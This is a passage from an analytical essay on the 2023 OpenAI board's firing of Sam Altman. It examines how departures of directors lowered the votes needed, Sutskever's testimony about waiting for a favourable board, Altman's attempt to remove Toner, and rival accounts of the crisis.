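When Hurd left, the threshold for firing Altman did not change, but Altman lost a chance to raise it. Until July, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could have elected new directors with Hurd's support. Adding two directors would have returned the threshold to five and kept it there even after Hurd left.

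The day after the firing, Loeber wrote that it would have been less likely if Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd, "or even just one of them", had still been on the board. At least two of them would have had to stay to block the firing by vote. With two, the board would have had eight members, and the four directors who fired Altman would have been one vote short of a majority. With one, it would have had seven, and the four would still have been a majority. A single extra director would have had to change one of their minds, and would have needed to know about the plan to do so. The four kept it from Brockman and would presumably have kept it from anyone else they thought close to Altman.

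### What Sutskever was waiting for

The best evidence that the exits mattered is Sutskever's deposition in *Musk v. Altman* on 1 October 2025. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, read him a sentence from Hagey's *Wall Street Journal* article, according to which he had been waiting until the board's dynamics would allow him to get Altman replaced. He confirmed it. When she asked which dynamics he meant, he answered, "That the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam." He said this had come about through "a sequence of rapid departures from the board for different reasons", though he could not remember who had left.

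Eddy then asked how long he had been planning to propose Altman's removal. Sutskever objected to the word "planning" because removing Altman "didn't seem feasible" until the departures. But he said he had been considering it for "at least a year", and he confirmed this at the trial in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). So he must have started thinking about it by November 2022, when the board still had nine members.

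There are some reasons to be cautious about Sutskever's answer. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, which he valued at about $7 billion at the trial, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. His answer also suited OpenAI, because it made the firing look premeditated. Toner has disputed his account of another matter, the board's brief talks about merging with Anthropic, as Zvi notes in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony*. But the answer doesn't make Sutskever look good, and it fits the change in the board's makeup. If Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd all seemed friendly to Altman, then Altman's side lost its majority, going from five of nine directors in January to three of seven by the end of March.

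Nearly eight months passed between the moment Sutskever's condition was met and the firing. He may not have known that he had a majority, since he testified that he did not talk to Toner or McCauley often in 2023. He also lost some of his responsibilities in October, which reflected friction with Altman and Brockman, and he later took his concerns to the board, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions*. One of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo and got most or all of its screenshots from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. He testified that the action he thought appropriate was "termination".

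A small board also made it easier to keep the plan secret. Sutskever sent the memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, because he felt that if Altman learned of their discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The four of them were already a majority of the six directors, so they didn't need to recruit anyone and had only two colleagues to hide the plan from. On a board of nine, Sutskever would have had to ask Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd for a fifth vote, and anyone who refused could have warned Altman.

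### The attempt to remove Toner

Altman was also trying to change the board that autumn. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a research paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safety practices and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. Altman told her he was concerned about its content. The Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, was investigating OpenAI, and he worried about how a director's criticism would look.

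Toner emailed the other directors about the paper and offered to answer questions. Altman spoke to some of them, and Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that he misrepresented what their colleagues thought. He told some directors that McCauley had said "Helen's obviously got to go", a description that McCauley rejected. According to Zvi's summary of Hagey's article, Altman told this to Sutskever. An OpenAI spokesperson said the account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection". But Bloomberg also reported that Altman, while negotiating his return, offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting directors' views, so he seems to have accepted at least part of the account.

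If Altman did invent McCauley's opinion, the vote count may explain why. Removing Toner from the six-member board took four votes. Sutskever testified that publishing the article was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that "at least at one point" he had supported removing her or asking her to leave. If Brockman agreed, Altman had three votes and needed either McCauley or D'Angelo. Alternatively, Toner might have resigned without a vote if she believed that most of her colleagues wanted her to.

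If Toner had left the board, five directors would have remained, and any three of them could have elected new ones. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, made this argument in a comment that Willison (2023) republished five days after the firing. He wrote that expelling Toner would have given Altman "a temporary majority" to appoint one director and then more. The new directors would naturally have agreed with Altman, giving him a permanent majority on the only body that oversaw him. Gwern thought that Altman and the other directors all understood this.

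The argument is weakest on Sutskever, who would have had to vote for both Toner's exit and Altman's candidates, although by his own account he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. If Toner had left, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would still have made up three of the five remaining directors, enough to fire Altman. Her departure would therefore have given Altman a safe majority only if Sutskever sided with him.

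Altman presumably thought Sutskever was on his side. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could not be certain that he wasn't, since he had at one point supported Toner's removal. They therefore had good reason to move quickly once they had his vote, and he did change sides within days of the firing.

The smaller board is less convincing as the reason for the firing itself. One of Bloomberg's sources said that directors had begun discussing Altman's removal earlier in the fall. The board was also wary of his proposed apology, because people might take a single incident for the whole reason. Toner had accused Altman of repeated dishonesty in an interview that Hetzner (2024) covered. She later testified that the directors had talked about "a pattern of behavior" and that there was "no one single cause", Fortune reported.

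### Three explanations of the crisis

Hagey gives the exits a larger role than most writers do. According to the sentence that Sutskever confirmed, he already wanted Altman replaced, and the new balance on the board let him try. Hagey also describes a struggle over board seats that probably began before anyone left, which suggests that distrust kept the seats empty. But in her account the exits did not set off the firing. According to TWiT's summary of her interview, the final straw came later, when Sutskever and Murati brought the board evidence about Altman's behaviour. Al-Sibai, in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, also takes power struggles to be the ultimate cause in Hagey's book.

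In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao puts more weight on ideology. According to Big Think, her introductory chapter attributes the firing to a rift in OpenAI's leadership. Altman's side thought that only a for-profit company could raise enough money to build AGI, and the other side thought private capital would get in the way of OpenAI's purpose. An article adapted from the book, summarised in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, concentrates on Sutskever's warning to three directors that Altman should not "have the finger on the button for AGI". The directors had already found that Altman had not been forthcoming with them about several matters. The size of the board plays no part in either summary.

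Ideology may explain some of the hostility, but it does not explain the timing well, since OpenAI had been taking investors' money since 2019 and larger boards had tolerated that for four years. The board departures help explain why the conflict came to a vote in 2023. Sutskever's memo and Toner's testimony both discuss Altman's honesty much more than private capital.

Zvi, who blamed Altman for not replacing his departed allies, argues that the empty seats led to the deadlock, and that the deadlock led to the power struggle. That order is doubtful if the struggle was already under way with nine directors. But he is right that leaving the seats empty was a mistake, since two more loyal directors would have made a board of eight and left the four who fired Altman one vote short of a majority. The mistake was easier to make at the time than it looks now. If Altman counted on Brockman and Sutskever,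 he would have expected three of the six votes, enough to block his firing.

### Could Hoffman have stopped it?

Two days after the firing, Semafor suggested that Hoffman "may have had enough stature to possibly stop the move". If Zilis and Hurd had still left, his vote alone would not have stopped it, so he would have had to persuade one of the four directors who voted to fire Altman.

With his business experience and his seat on Microsoft's board, Hoffman might well have foreseen the staff revolt and Microsoft's reaction, and he could have warned the directors. Sutskever testified that he had not expected OpenAI's employees "to feel strongly either way" about the firing. A person familiar with the events told Bloomberg that the directors had not anticipated how quickly the staff would rally to Altman. Hoffman would probably have objected to the firing itself too. Afterwards he called around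 to find out whether Altman had committed some clear offence, and he later told *The New Yorker* that he had looked for embezzlement or sexual harassment and "just found nothing".

On the other hand, Hoffman might have struggled to persuade Sutskever, who had felt betrayed when Hoffman helped found Inflection. The four directors who fired Altman would also have had good reason to hide their plans from Hoffman.

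Sutskever called the process "rushed" and said he thought this was because the board was "inexperienced" in "board matters". An investor quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *These Are The People That Fired OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* also said in 2023 that the board lacked much traditional governance after Hoffman left. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called the firing "amateur city" at the trial, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

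The memo partly supports this. Sutskever relied heavily on what Murati told him. He did not speak to several of the memo's named witnesses, and when Eddy asked why, he said that it "didn't occur" to him. He said he has since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". A director like Hoffman might have insisted on those conversations before anyone voted. So the exits may have made the firing more careless as well as easier, but they were not the only reason for the haste. The board still had experienced members, since Sutskever had been a director for more than five years and D'Angelo ran a company, and the four also hurried because they were afraid that Altman would find out.

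### Would a larger board have fired him anyway?

Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd might not all have voted for Altman. Zilis considered him a friend, but she testified that several incidents during her time on the board had made her concerned about his candour, Piedmont Exedra reported. She said the proposed energy deal with Helion was "super out of left field" and gave her a bad feeling in the pit of her stomach. Her vote would have given the four directors who fired Altman a majority even on a board of nine.

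But she said this as a witness in a lawsuit that the father of her children had brought against Altman, and her doubts may have been milder in early 2023. Altman had also helped her keep her seat the year before. Sutskever would have taken a serious risk by asking for her vote, and there is no sign that he knew about her doubts.

A larger board would probably have heard many of the same complaints, since several senior executives were unhappy with Altman. The one precedent, though not a close one, is an earlier attempt to remove him that failed. Willison quotes a passage in which Metz and colleagues reported that a senior scientist and other researchers had asked the board to push Altman out before they left to form Anthropic. The scientist was evidently Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. OpenAI's tax filing for 2020, around the time he left, lists eight directors, including Sutskever,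 who does not seem to have been on Amodei's side. Sutskever testified that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and that Altman should have rejected those conditions outright. Without Sutskever's support, the researchers might have failed with a smaller board too.

OpenAI's next board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reports that the firm's lawyers examined 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. The summary that OpenAI published attributed the firing to a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the earlier board, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. OpenAI released no full report, and Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, called the investigation "mostly fake".

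Even if WilmerHale was right, the exits could still have mattered. Distrust explains why four directors wanted to fire Altman, but four votes were enough only because other directors had left. WilmerHale also found that the board had "broad discretion" to fire him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". If so, reasonable directors could have voted either way, and the outcome depended heavily on who they were. Zvi disagrees about Altman's conduct and thinks that if Hagey's facts are right, "any responsible board" would have removed him. By that standard, the original nine directors should have fired Altman too, but Zvi counts five of them as loyal to him, which suggests that they would not have.

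### Why four votes were not enough to keep him out

The four had the votes to fire Altman but could not make the decision last. In Hagey's account, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, they failed to persuade OpenAI's executives and employees that somebody should replace him. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees signed the letter threatening to quit. Many also had a financial reason to want him back. A planned sale of employees' shares would have valued the company at $90 billion, and Hagey told TWiT that employees "were looking at millions of dollars each" and thought their equity would be worthless if Altman left. Microsoft's offer of jobs made their threat to quit credible. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 people who might join the board if Altman returned.

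None of this pressure depended on the number of directors. If five of nine directors had fired Altman with as little explanation, they would have faced the same letter and the same offer from Microsoft. They might have held out longer if the fifth vote had come from someone employees and investors trusted. Hoffman was the obvious candidate, but he looked for a kind of offence that the four directors had never alleged.
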